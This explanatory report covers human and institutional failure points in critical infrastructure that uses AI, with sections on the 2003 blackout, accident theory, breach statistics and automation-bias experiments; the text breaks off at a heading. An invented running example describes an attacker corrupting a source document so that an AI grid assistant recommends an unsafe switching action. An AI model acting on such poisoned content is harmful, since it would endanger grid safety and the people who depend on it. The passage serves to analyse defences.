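# Human and institutional failure points in critical infrastructure that uses AI

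## What is critical infrastructure, and where is AI used in it?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. Electricity, water, transport and communications are the standard examples. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI security by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also counts healthcare and financial services. In the United States, private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*. Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, detect faults and advise staff, and some early adopters let it control equipment.

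A wrong AI output does more harm in critical infrastructure than in most businesses. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts an AI failure at a bank, which might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a failure in a utility's AI-enabled control system, which might cut off power and water. The study also cites a precedent from the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

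One view is that as engineers make machines more secure and reliable, failures in critical infrastructure come less from technology and more from people, from information that does not reach those who need it, and from organisations and regulators that do not act. Judging this view requires some knowledge of what a modern plant contains, who supplied it and who monitors it.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

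Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve or the relay that trips a circuit breaker. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and payroll. A fault in IT can lose data or money, while a fault in OT can move something heavy, hot or poisonous. The two used to be well separated. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) describes a forty-year shift in OT from mechanical to digital controls, and a thirty-year shift from isolated networks to ones that use internet protocols.

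Engineers commonly picture the whole arrangement as a stack, called the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the head office at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, that uses this stack to show where AI fits. The table draws on that guidance.

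| Purdue level | What sits there | One AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Sensor readings supply the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one part of a process automatically | A lightweight model inside the controller detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervisory | The screens and software, often called SCADA, through which staff watch and direct one process | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
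| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that cover a whole site, including "historians", which store past readings | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and corporate systems | Language models and agents improve business processes |

CISA and its partners describe these as "established and potential" uses without saying which are which, so the table shows where AI could be used but not how widely it is used now. As a rule of thumb, they say that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Some recent tools for electricity control rooms don't fit that rule well.

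### Three kinds of AI, and whether they advise or act

Predictive machine learning is the oldest kind of AI that matters here. A model learns patterns from past data and predicts a number, such as tomorrow's demand, or a category, such as "this bearing is failing". Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, plans to use a Google weather model in this way. The utility's finance chief said, according to Utility Dive, that a one-degree error in the forecast can swing demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Simpler automation is older still. Much of a plant runs on fixed rules that an engineer wrote, such as "if the tank is full, close the valve", rather than on patterns learned from data.

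A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary prose. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, offers one for control rooms called aLLarMa. EPRI (2026) says staff can ask it plain-English questions about alarms and get back a ranking of the urgent ones. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a similar effort from a US national laboratory, including an alarm tool whose AI model runs on the premises. Such assistants can give different answers to the same question, because their designers usually build in some randomness, and they can produce false statements that read exactly like true ones. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

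Agents are software that carries out a series of steps by itself, often with a language model choosing them. Santee Cooper plans to use generative AI to write first drafts and agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", though it declined to tell reporters which processes. Lee reports that some companies are exploring the use of agents at battery, solar and wind farms.

Whether an AI system acts on the physical world depends on what it is connected to, so even a simple forecasting model does if it is wired directly to a generator, unlike a very capable language model that only writes summaries. For AI that advises, CISA and its partners suggest putting each recommendation through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are warier of AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before staff know of it, and they advise infrastructure operators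 to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. But AI that only advises is in practice making the decisions if staff approve every suggestion. This can happen because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite evidence to the contrary.

### Who does what

A company that buys an AI product for its control room may never deal with the *developer*, the firm that made the model. It buys from a *vendor*, often a long-standing supplier of control software, which builds the model into a product. A *system integrator* then connects the product to the equipment on site. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes work to map how vendors are adding AI to the main systems for monitoring grids, managing energy and handling outages. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which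 may need an internet connection to work.

The *infrastructure operator* is the organisation that owns or runs the infrastructure, not the person at the controls. It decides what to buy, what the AI may access or control, which procedures apply and who gets trained. Its *control-room staff* monitor and direct the physical process from hour to hour.

Outside the company, an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC) passes warnings among the firms in one sector, and a *regulator* sets and enforces rules. A company usually has more than one regulator. In US electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the high-voltage system under certification from a federal commission, while state commissions supervise local utilities.

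In joint guidance, CISA and its partners ask infrastructure operators to agree in advance with the AI manufacturer, the operational technology supplier and any integrator on who is responsible for what. They also ask vendors that discover a product can give improper advice to tell their customers. These requests are sensible, but all of the guidance is voluntary.

### Hardening, and the places where it runs out

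*Technical hardening* covers changes to hardware, software or models that make them less likely to fail or be broken into. One example from the joint guidance is to have the plant push its data to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no ready-made path to the plant's controllers.

A *human failure point* is a place where safety depends on a person noticing, judging or acting, and that person may fail to do so. For example, if an AI tool ranks a serious alarm near the bottom of its list, safety depends on whether somebody on shift reads that far down.

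An *institutional failure point* is a point where safety depends on an organisation's or regulator's rules, resources, incentives or decisions, which may fail. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research company, found an example in its 2026 survey of industrial security. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, according to security leaders, office IT security staff must attend 83% of their rehearsals for a cyber incident, while plant managers and frontline engineers, who would have to keep the process going by hand, must attend only 58%. SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was small. In the main survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said that their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

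A failure point can be both human and institutional, as in many of the cases that people call "human error". In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk. If a veteran is ill when an incident happens, that looks like a human failure point, but it is also institutional because the organization had, deliberately or not, left nobody else who knew the job.

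### A running example

Thapa and colleagues sketch an invented case in which all the parties have a role. Adapted a little, it goes like this.

A transmission company, which carries electricity over high-voltage lines, buys an AI assistant from a vendor. The assistant sorts incoming incidents and suggests switching actions (which lines and breakers to open or close), drawing on engineering manuals, old incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories. An attacker corrupts one of those documents before it reaches the company. *An institution could stop the failure here* by requiring a check on the origin of every document the assistant uses, but the company has no such rule. Engineers at another firm with the same product notice some odd advice. *A message could stop the failure here*, through the vendor or the sector's ISAC, but the engineers tell nobody outside their firm.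 Weeks later, a storm sets off many alarms at once during the night shift. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and that reads like the company's own procedure. *A person could stop the failure here* by refusing the advice or checking it against another source, but the staff are tired, short of time and working with incomplete information, so they accept it. The switching puts extra stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools reuse the same corrupted document, which slows the engineers trying to work out what went wrong. *An institution could still limit the damage here* with a rehearsed fallback (a tested way to run the process by conventional automation or by hand) and a contract that assigned diagnosis of the assistant to either the vendor or the company, but the company has neither.

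An out-of-date manual that nobody withdrew could have led to the same bad advice without any attacker. The trouble starts with a technical weakness, the assistant's inability to tell a sound document from a corrupted one, so the case does not prove that people and institutions are the weak part. An engineer would call for better software and a safety manager for better staffing, and both would be reasonable.

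### How much AI is in use

The number of control rooms with anything like that assistant is unknown, and official statistics are little help. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that since November 2025 the Bureau has asked about AI in "any of its business functions". A water company that uses a chatbot to draft letters therefore counts the same as one that uses AI to help run its pumps.

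Surveys of people who work with OT come closer, though vendors paid for several of them. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and the polling firm Sapio Research surveyed more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries. RCR Wireless (2026) reports that 61% of the organisations run AI in live operations and that only 20% consider their deployments mature and fully scaled. The respondents came from 21 industrial sectors, so the 61% is not a figure for critical infrastructure specifically.

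Estimates of AI use in OT can vary greatly with the wording of the question, so the same survey can be quoted to show that AI is everywhere in OT or hardly there. In July 2026, two security vendors published a survey by Takepoint Research. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, while 7.9% had deployed it for several functions.

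Much of the remaining data also concerns AI that guards the network rather than AI that helps run the process. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* covers a 2026 survey of critical infrastructure organisations by Bridewell, a security services firm, in which 36% used AI to automate incident response and 35% used it to support the search for intruders. Muncaster's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports SANS's finding that a third of organisations were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. That figure includes ordinary automation as well as AI.

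None of these figures separates AI that advises from AI that acts, the distinction that matters most for safety. Lee writes that power grids and factories are moving AI from supporting roles "into the control loop", but he gives no count, and he runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security. Advisory and predictive uses are probably common, and direct control by AI is probably still the exception, but this judgement rests on scattered examples and better data could prove it wrong.

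Even regulators lack data on how widely utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of AI use by the state's gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission could name some uses, such as a National Grid system that helps to free up grid capacity for large customers and the New York Power Authority's analysis of drone images to manage vegetation, but it wrote that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". It ordered every utility to file a complete inventory of its AI use, along with its AI policies and procedures. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings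 were due within 60 days, in mid-November 2026.

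## Do failures move to people and institutions as the technology improves?

There is no good count of AI failures in infrastructure by cause, so anyone judging whether failures are moving to people and institutions has to rely on older evidence from aviation, power grids, data centres and computer break-ins. The claim that they are moving also combines four different ideas, each with its own remedy.

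### Four readings of the claim

On the weakest reading, the human share of failures rises only because technical failures fall while human failures stay constant. Suppose a water company has 100 failures a year, 80 technical and 20 human. Its engineers replace the worst equipment, and technical failures drop to 20. Human failures stay at 20, so their share rises from 20% to 50%, although nobody has performed any worse.

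Now suppose that people do get worse, perhaps because they are out of practice, and make 30 mistakes a year.

| | Technical failures | Human failures | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| After hardening, people perform as before | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| After hardening, people make more mistakes | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |

Human failures have risen from 20 to 30 a year and now make up most of the total, but the total has still fallen from 100 to 50. Human failures would have to reach 80 a year to cancel the gain. This assumes every failure does equal harm, which may be wrong. If each of the ten extra human failures did six times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the company's total harm would be unchanged. It is therefore hard to judge safety from a rising human share without also knowing the number and severity of failures.

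Failures may also move to people because attackers look for the easiest way in. When software gets harder to break into, an intruder may phone the help desk and ask for a password instead. This raises the number of failures through people as well as their share. Accidental faults don't behave like this, since making a pump's bearing more durable doesn't cause the pump to fail in some other way.

Automation can also create mistakes that nobody could have made before. For example, someone who relies on an alarm instead of reading the gauges can fail to notice that the alarm has stopped working. Experiments on automation bias measure one form of this problem. Pendleton and colleagues add that as AI displaces human labour, people will have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. People might then make fewer mistakes in total because fewer of them are working, but each remaining person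 would matter more.

On the last reading, organisations become the limit on how fast problems get fixed. Suppose a utility takes an hour to contain a fault. The detector takes ten minutes to notice it, and staff take fifty to check the alarm, find a manager and get approval. A detector that needed only one minute would cut the total to 51 minutes, 50 of which would still be staff time. Thapa and colleagues therefore want infrastructure operators to measure the full time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour to its containment, including the time to interpret, escalate and approve, as well as the detector's speed and accuracy.

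If people and institutions account for a larger share of failures only because technical failures have fallen, the right response may be to keep hardening the technology. If attackers have started targeting people instead, the operator needs better identity checks, and if automation is causing the errors, the tool needs to be redesigned. These measures won't help much where the organisation is the bottleneck. In that case, the infrastructure operator needs more staff, clearer authority or a bigger budget.

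### What accident theory predicts

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), distinguished active errors from latent failures. An active error is a mistake by someone working directly with the process, such as a pilot or a control-room worker, and its effects appear almost immediately. A latent failure is a decision by a designer, manager or maintenance planner that can go unnoticed for years, until it combines with a local trigger. On this view, people at the controls mostly inherit a system's defects. Most accidents involve both active errors and latent failures, so some of the apparent movement of failures towards institutions could come from investigators changing where they look.

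Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two properties of dangerous systems. One is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and staff cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with no slack in which to stop it. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in a system with both: they may be rare, but they follow from the design, and better staff or managers will not eliminate them. Safety devices can make things worse, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

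If Perrow is right, many failures are the fault of neither the person at the controls nor the organisation, and calling them "human error" just because a person was present is misleading. The theory is hard to test, though, because almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s found organisations that ran very hazardous systems for years with few serious accidents, which suggests that good management matters more than Perrow thought.

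The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how good management can erode. In his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, he described everyday work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers try to avoid financial failure and staff try to avoid exhaustion, and both efforts tend to push work towards the safety boundary. Nobody notices the danger at the time, because a shortcut that weakens one defence seems harmless while the others still hold.

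Rasmussen's account gives a reason to doubt the middle row of the table above, where machines improve and people carry on as before. Hardening gives an organisation extra margin, which it may use up by cutting a shift, putting off maintenance or running the equipment harder. Human failures could then rise *because* the technology improved.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history shows all of this in one afternoon. It involved no AI, and the conventional software only sounded alarms and estimated the state of the grid. This account follows the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

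FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. MISO was its *reliability coordinator*, a body that watches over the grids of many companies. American Electric Power (AEP) was a neighbouring utility, and PJM was AEP's coordinator.

MISO lost its view of the grid first. It relied on a "state estimator", software that turns scattered measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, and on a second program that uses that picture to test whether the grid could survive another fault. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran it every five minutes and fixed the problem by about 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. By then another line, in PJM's territory, had gone out of service. The estimator failed again because MISO's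 model still showed that line as working. MISO did not have both tools fully back until 16:04.

A large generating unit on Lake Erie had shut down at 13:31. FirstEnergy did not check whether its grid could withstand a further loss, and did not routinely run such checks.

Soon after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Most of the control system went on collecting correct data, but the control room received no more alarms. The company had no alarm to warn staff of this failure, so to the people on shift the silence looked like a sign that nothing was wrong. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm software failed too. A backup server took over automatically, with the alarm program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Some of the paper chart recorders kept scrolling while their pens drew a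 flat line, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. They believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff had not told the control room about the failure and did not ask whether the alarms were working again. No one in the control room told them the alarms were dead until 15:42. The two groups then discussed restarting the whole system but decided against it because the grid was by then precarious.

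Outsiders had been phoning FirstEnergy for over an hour. At 14:32 AEP called to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly tripped (shut itself off). The person at FirstEnergy had no matching alarm and dismissed the report. Then, between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees, shut off and stayed off. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines.

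Each of the neighbours had some of the information. MISO received signals that breakers had opened on the first line, but its software listed them as breaker changes without showing that the line was lost, and staff only discovered the loss from the logs that evening. AEP saw the third line overloading and at 15:35 asked PJM to arrange relief, but neither knew that the second line had been lost three minutes earlier. Investigators later calculated that the relief would have made little difference. Only deliberately cutting off many customers around Cleveland would have worked, and FirstEnergy, which would have had to do it, did not know it had a problem.

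Just before 16:06 another major line tripped, and within minutes the failure spread beyond Ohio and hit an area with about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

At 15:05, an hour before the cascade, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults. There was time to act, but nobody with the power to act had the information. That fits the idea that automation creates new errors, since only people who depend on alarms can be misled when the alarms don't sound. It also fits Reason's and Rasmussen's accounts. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before and had last had a major update in 1998, and the company had already decided to replace the system. Its tree-cutting was within normal industry practice, which was inadequate.

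The industry's rules had the same weakness. NERC, which oversees grid reliability, set standards by a vote of its members and could not enforce them. A company found deficient in an audit was not required to fix the problems. Standards became mandatory later. But one blackout cannot show a trend, and an engineer could fairly reply that this one started with a software bug and that a simple technical fix, an alert for when the alarm system failed, might well have prevented it.

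### Where the investigation stops

The cause assigned to the blackout depends on how far back an inquiry goes. Investigators who stopped at the trees would blame maintenance, those who went back to the frozen alarms would blame software, and those who looked at the dismissed phone call would blame the person who took it. Investigators who went back further would blame an IT department that didn't talk to the control room, and further still, a regulator with no authority.

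These choices appeared in the coverage. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) attributed the blackout to "operator error", line maintenance and a lack of reactive power (the part of the electricity flow that maintains voltage). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had expressly rejected the last of these. It wrote that a shortage of reactive power "was an issue", but that the cause was poor management of reactive power, along with deficient company policies and a failure to follow industry policies. It described these as long-standing institutional failures.

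They reached that conclusion partly because they tied the word "cause" to the organisations whose job was to foresee trouble and prepare for it. Investigators who start from this definition will find organisations at fault, just as those who look for the last person to touch the controls will find a person. By 1990, Rasmussen had noticed the general problem that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar explanation or a cause they know how to fix.

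This affects every statistic on human error. If investigators learn to look further back for causes, as many have since Reason's book, the records will show failures moving from individuals to institutions even if the failures themselves have not changed.

### What the long-run numbers show

Aviation has the longest record. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed a widely used system for classifying aviation errors, estimated that 70% to 80% of accidents involve human error, meaning that somebody's mistake contributed, though the same accident may also have had a mechanical cause. In work published around 2000, they also observed that accidents from purely mechanical causes had fallen sharply over some forty years, while accidents with a human contribution had fallen more slowly. Both kinds of accident became rarer and the human share rose, which fits the modest, arithmetical reading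 almost exactly.

The share of failures due to people does not have to rise, however. Susan Baker and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied 558 US airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002 and reported in 2008 that pilot error had declined by about 40%, while the overall mishap rate stayed about the same. They suggested that better training and technology that supports pilots' decisions had helped.

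Data centres, which now carry much of the world's communications, have a shorter record. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) draws on surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. In 2020, 74% of the companies surveyed had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years. The figure has fallen in every survey since, to 50% in 2025, though the last few drops were small.

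Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor in outages, never as the primary cause, and finds it in nine out of ten. Power failures are the leading cause of outages with real impact. The same outage can therefore be correctly counted as a power failure in one chart and as human error in another.

ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* reports that, in the previous year's edition of the survey, people had a direct or indirect role in 66% to 80% of serious incidents. Data centres may fit the pattern in the table above, with fewer outages and a rising human share, but these figures are not enough to establish that. "Nine out of ten outages" and "66 to 80 percent of serious incidents" may rest on different definitions, and the two articles give different starting figures, with ITdaily giving 78% for 2020. The survey also counts companies that had an outage,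 not outages, so it can't show whether the number of human failures rose or fell.

The Uptime Institute reports that the most common source of human-error outages is staff not following procedures. Unclear or inconsistent procedures are also common, and these are latent failures in Reason's sense. Donnellan and colleagues also describe something very like Rasmussen's drift. Both the grid and the data centres now run much closer to capacity. Equipment is scarce, so some owners buy it second-hand or from suppliers with no track record in data centres, which may already have contributed to several failures. Fewer outages come from a single broken part, and more come from complicated interactions between software, networks and outside services, much as Perrow would have expected. Better design may be making data centres safer while these pressures offset some of the gain.

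Recent data on computer break-ins count against the idea that attackers turn to people as systems get harder to break. If they did, stolen passwords should be gaining ground on software flaws as a way in, but they have lost ground. The telecoms company Verizon analyses thousands of breaches each year, and its 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%, as eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports. This was the first time in the series' 19 years that software flaws ranked first.

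The share of breaches involving people has barely changed. People contributed to 62% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports a share of around 60% in 2025 and roughly the same the year before. Most of this human element consists of attackers exploiting people, rather than people making errors. In Verizon's 2025 breakdown, reproduced by the security company DomainTools, credential abuse featured in 32% of breaches, social tricks such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14%, and people interacting with malicious software in 7%, with some overlap. Stolen passwords may also be as much the result of a weak login system as of their owners' behavior.

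Some of Verizon's other figures do suggest that failures are moving to people. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports a 40% rise in the success of social engineering through mobile phones. It also reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tools, a new kind of human failure that could not exist without AI, tripled to 45% and leaked more data.

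There is a clearer trend towards breaches that involve other organisations. The share involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose from 15% to 30% and then to 48% over three editions. We can't tell from a supplier's involvement whether a machine, a person or a contract failed, but it does mean that a company's safety increasingly depends on other organisations' decisions.

The rise in attacks through software flaws is partly an organisational problem. According to Verizon figures reported by Hive Security (2026), the median time to patch a flaw that attackers were already known to be using rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of such flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in these attacks more on slow patching than on help from AI. When an attacker uses a flaw that has had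 a fix for weeks, the statistics record a software failure, even though the organisation failed to install the fix in time. These findings cover businesses of every kind and mostly concern office IT, so they are only indirect evidence about power stations and waterworks.

### The CSIRO framework

Thapa and colleagues' review for CSIRO deals directly with critical infrastructure. They sort the security risks of advanced AI into five categories, which they call risk dynamics.

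| Risk dynamic | What it asks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can an attacker get in through data, models or suppliers? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How does a failure in one system spread to others? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who is really in control when something goes wrong? | 40 |
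| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect the failure, respond and recover? | 35 |

To fill in these headings, they broke each question into ten narrower ones. They screened 250 papers and reports, mostly published since 2015, and kept 226. They recorded which of the 50 narrow questions each source addressed and merged the results into 21 categories. One source could count under several headings, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 226.

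They conclude that organisational limits "increasingly shape, rather than merely follow from," how secure a system is. This is plausible, because security teams lack people who understand AI, the tools for auditing it are immature, rules lag behind, and approval takes a long time. Each of these delays the response to a failure and gives it longer to spread. Weak organisations are also worse at prevention, because a company that keeps no list of its AI systems can hardly protect them. On this account, response capacity is the last stage of an incident and also makes the other four risks better or worse.

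Thapa and colleagues' conclusion is best taken as expert judgement about how organisations make AI failures worse, not as a measurement showing that the problem is growing. They warn that their source counts show how much has been written, "not incident frequency or relative operational importance". Read as incident rates, the counts would give nearly the opposite result, with new capabilities more than four times as important as organisational response. The word "increasingly" also describes a change over time, but the review does not compare one year with another. And because response capacity was one of the five headings from the start, Thapa and colleagues were likely to find something to put under it, a sort of bias they acknowledge.

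### Is the technology really getting more secure?

All four readings assume that someone is hardening the technology. In much of critical infrastructure this work has hardly begun, and it makes little sense to discuss what will fail once the machines are secure while they still have many old, known vulnerabilities.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave this objection strong support on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), but none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. It wrote that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed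 for years.

Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier, blaming vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes the exposure to "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In the United States, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The resulting report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, lists stronger baseline cybersecurity as one of three areas for action.

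The NCSC's statement seriously weakens the idea that better technology is pushing failures onto people, because the technology in these cases had not improved. At the water company, most of the 80 technical failures remain. But the statement is good evidence that organisations are the limit on how fast problems get fixed. The weaknesses and their remedies were familiar, but nobody had the time, money or authority to apply the remedies.

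That statement also covers only the attacks of one autumn. A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find. Good practice might stop fewer future attacks. Verizon's figures could also soon be outdated, since Verizon (2026) acknowledges that its data predate the latest AI models.

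Defenders have these models too, and their software is improving quickly as a result. Horne said that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Somebody still has to install each of those fixes. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In December the agency advised organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours, but the median organisation in Verizon's latest data took 43 days.

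## Why do control-room staff miss AI errors, and can they still take over?

A fully patched AI system can still give bad advice. Safety then depends on whether control-room staff notice the error in time and whether they can run the process without the AI. Psychologists have studied both questions for decades, mostly with autopilots and industrial controllers. Few experiments have tested AI advice in working control rooms, so most of the evidence comes from older machines or other professions.

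### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on the people who remain. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, and leave staff the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, staff keep two jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought automation made both harder.

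Taking over requires practice. A skilled person moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unskilled one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this has lost the skill, and may not be able to tell whether the process is swinging because of a fault or their own handling. Staff usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than normal.

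Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Nobody at FirstEnergy noticed when its alarms stopped working in 2003. Making staff keep a written log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

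Bainbridge's most serious objection is to asking a person to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than people do. The person cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for this check if it wasn't good enough to make the decision.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper draws on a handful of earlier studies and reports no new experiment, so its claims are best read as predictions. It also assumes that an engineer has written down the rules the computer follows. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so checking its decisions is harder than checking a computer's was in 1983.

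### Automation bias in the laboratory

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The night shift that accepted the unsafe switching advice made an error of commission.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, a longer report Skitka wrote for NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that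 the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
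| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. They seem to have erred more because they handed over responsibility than because they trusted the aid too much. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the group on average underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

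The bottom row shows that people with the aid still did better overall. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but it does net harm if a mistake on one of those 12 is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. In a control room, the events that an AI system gets wrong could easily be the unusual ones, where mistakes often do more harm.

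Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. A second person made no difference to the number of errors, which is a concern for infrastructure operators that rely on a second signature. Telling people that they must verify every instruction made no difference either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance was the only measure that helped. It cut the wrong instructions people followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission.

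Students earning course credit are a poor stand-in for experienced power-grid operators, so error rates in a control room are likely to differ. But Skitka reports that a companion study also found the bias in professional pilots flying in pairs, so expertise does not eliminate it.

### Complacency when the machine is usually right

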